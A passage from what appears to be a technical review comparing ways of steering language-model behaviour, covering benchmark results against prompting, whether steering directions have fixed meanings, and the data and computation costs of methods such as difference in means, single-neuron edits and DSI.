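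On the 2B model, several methods raised the overall score by less than 0.1 and are left out of this comparison. They include both ways of choosing autoencoder features and AUSteer, which steers a few selected units. A control, the difference in means computed after shuffling the labels, also raised the score by less than 0.1, as expected. These results are discouraging for steering with untrained features, but Yang and colleagues did not test neurons chosen by their output, which is how Shone and Dunlap chose theirs.

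The measures may understate the damage from steering. Five of the eleven use only the model's scores for fixed answer options, so they don't test its written replies. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

Cai and colleagues found a similar gap between prompting and steering on instructions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This matters because Gemma may be an unfavourable choice for testing steering, since the Gemma models in Liu's study collapsed so early. Across the three models Cai and colleagues tested, prompted models followed five simple formatting instructions 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 28% to 39% for the best steering method for each model. Steering often produced lowercase text, but it never made a model end its reply with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" That is unsurprising, because a constant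 push doesn't specify when the reply should end or which words should come last.

The best steering method beat prompting on all three models in conversations that required using tools over several turns. Success rates were 10.5% with steering and 9.5% with prompting on Qwen, 7.0% and 4.7% on Llama, and 1.17% and 1.00% on Gemma. Success was rare with either method, and the difference on Gemma amounts to one conversation in 600. On Llama, a classifier-based vector shortened the model's mathematical reasoning by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt shortened it by 30%, and accuracy fell much less, to 47.2%.

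### Whether a direction has a fixed meaning

People often name a steering vector after what it does, such as "the sentiment vector". The idea behind such names is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that directions in activation space correspond to concepts. Hewitt argues against relying on it. In one common version, a larger amount of a direction means more of its concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt gives a counterexample to each claim. One vector steers towards four different tasks at four strengths, and the sum of two vectors steers towards an unrelated task.

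Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, so one objection is that they are artificial. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt also thinks that anyone who cares about the distinction should define what makes a vector natural. This is a fair reply to someone who trusts a difference in means on principle. But the experiments show only that such directions exist, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

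The warning applies less directly to a single neuron. Hewitt could adjust every number in the vector until it had four effects, whereas an editor can adjust only the neuron's activation. Later layers were also trained on the neuron's output within its usual range of activation, so they had a chance to learn a consistent response to it, and Shone and Dunlap found that the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Outside that range, the training gives no such reason to expect consistency. A gated neuron can also have different functions at positive and negative activations, so reversing the sign may introduce a new behaviour instead of the opposite one.

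The warning applies much more strongly to sets of neurons with individually learned strengths. DSI, for example, optimises up to several thousand pushes, so it could similarly produce an effect that holds only at one strength. Halving all the pushes in such a set may not halve the change in behaviour.

### Costs in data, training and precision

| Method | Data for a new behaviour | Training | Limits on precision |
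|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description | None | No continuous control of strength |
| Difference in means | Contrasting examples | None | Includes accidental differences between the examples |
| Trained vector | Examples of wanted replies, often with contrasts | Gradient descent for each behaviour | May have a different effect at another strength |
| Autoencoder feature | None, if someone has described the features | Expensive, but done once for all behaviours | The wanted feature may be missing |
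| Single neuron | None with descriptions, otherwise contrasting examples | None | The model fixes the available directions |
| DSI | Examples with right answers | Repeated optimisation for each behaviour | Some chosen units serve many behaviours |
| Finetuning or LoRA | Examples of wanted replies | Gradient descent on weights | Hard to tell which changes matter |

Methods need very different amounts of data. Yang and colleagues gave most methods 72 pairs of replies per concept. With only a few examples, the difference in means kept a relatively large share of its full effect, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more examples. But the full effect of the difference in means was much weaker, so this doesn't make it the better choice for small datasets.

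The methods differ even more in how much computation they need. A difference in means over 200 prompts takes 200 forward passes. DSI used 100 prompts of each kind and ran the optimisation ten times, with up to 50 steps per run. If every step processes the 100 prompts without examples once, that is up to 50,000 forward and backward passes, not counting any extra passes used to choose step sizes. An autoencoder takes far more computation to train, but once one has been released for a model, other people can use it with almost no extra computation. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no separate training, and Arora and colleagues found that they give as sparse a description of its computations as autoencoder features do.

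An edit to only a few neurons can still be imprecise. Steering one neuron changes a single activation, but the neuron's output vector usually has components in nearly every dimension of the residual stream, just as a steering vector does. With 64 units, DSI adds 64 such vectors. With a small set, though, an editor can inspect each neuron and remove neurons from the set one at a time to see which side effects disappear.
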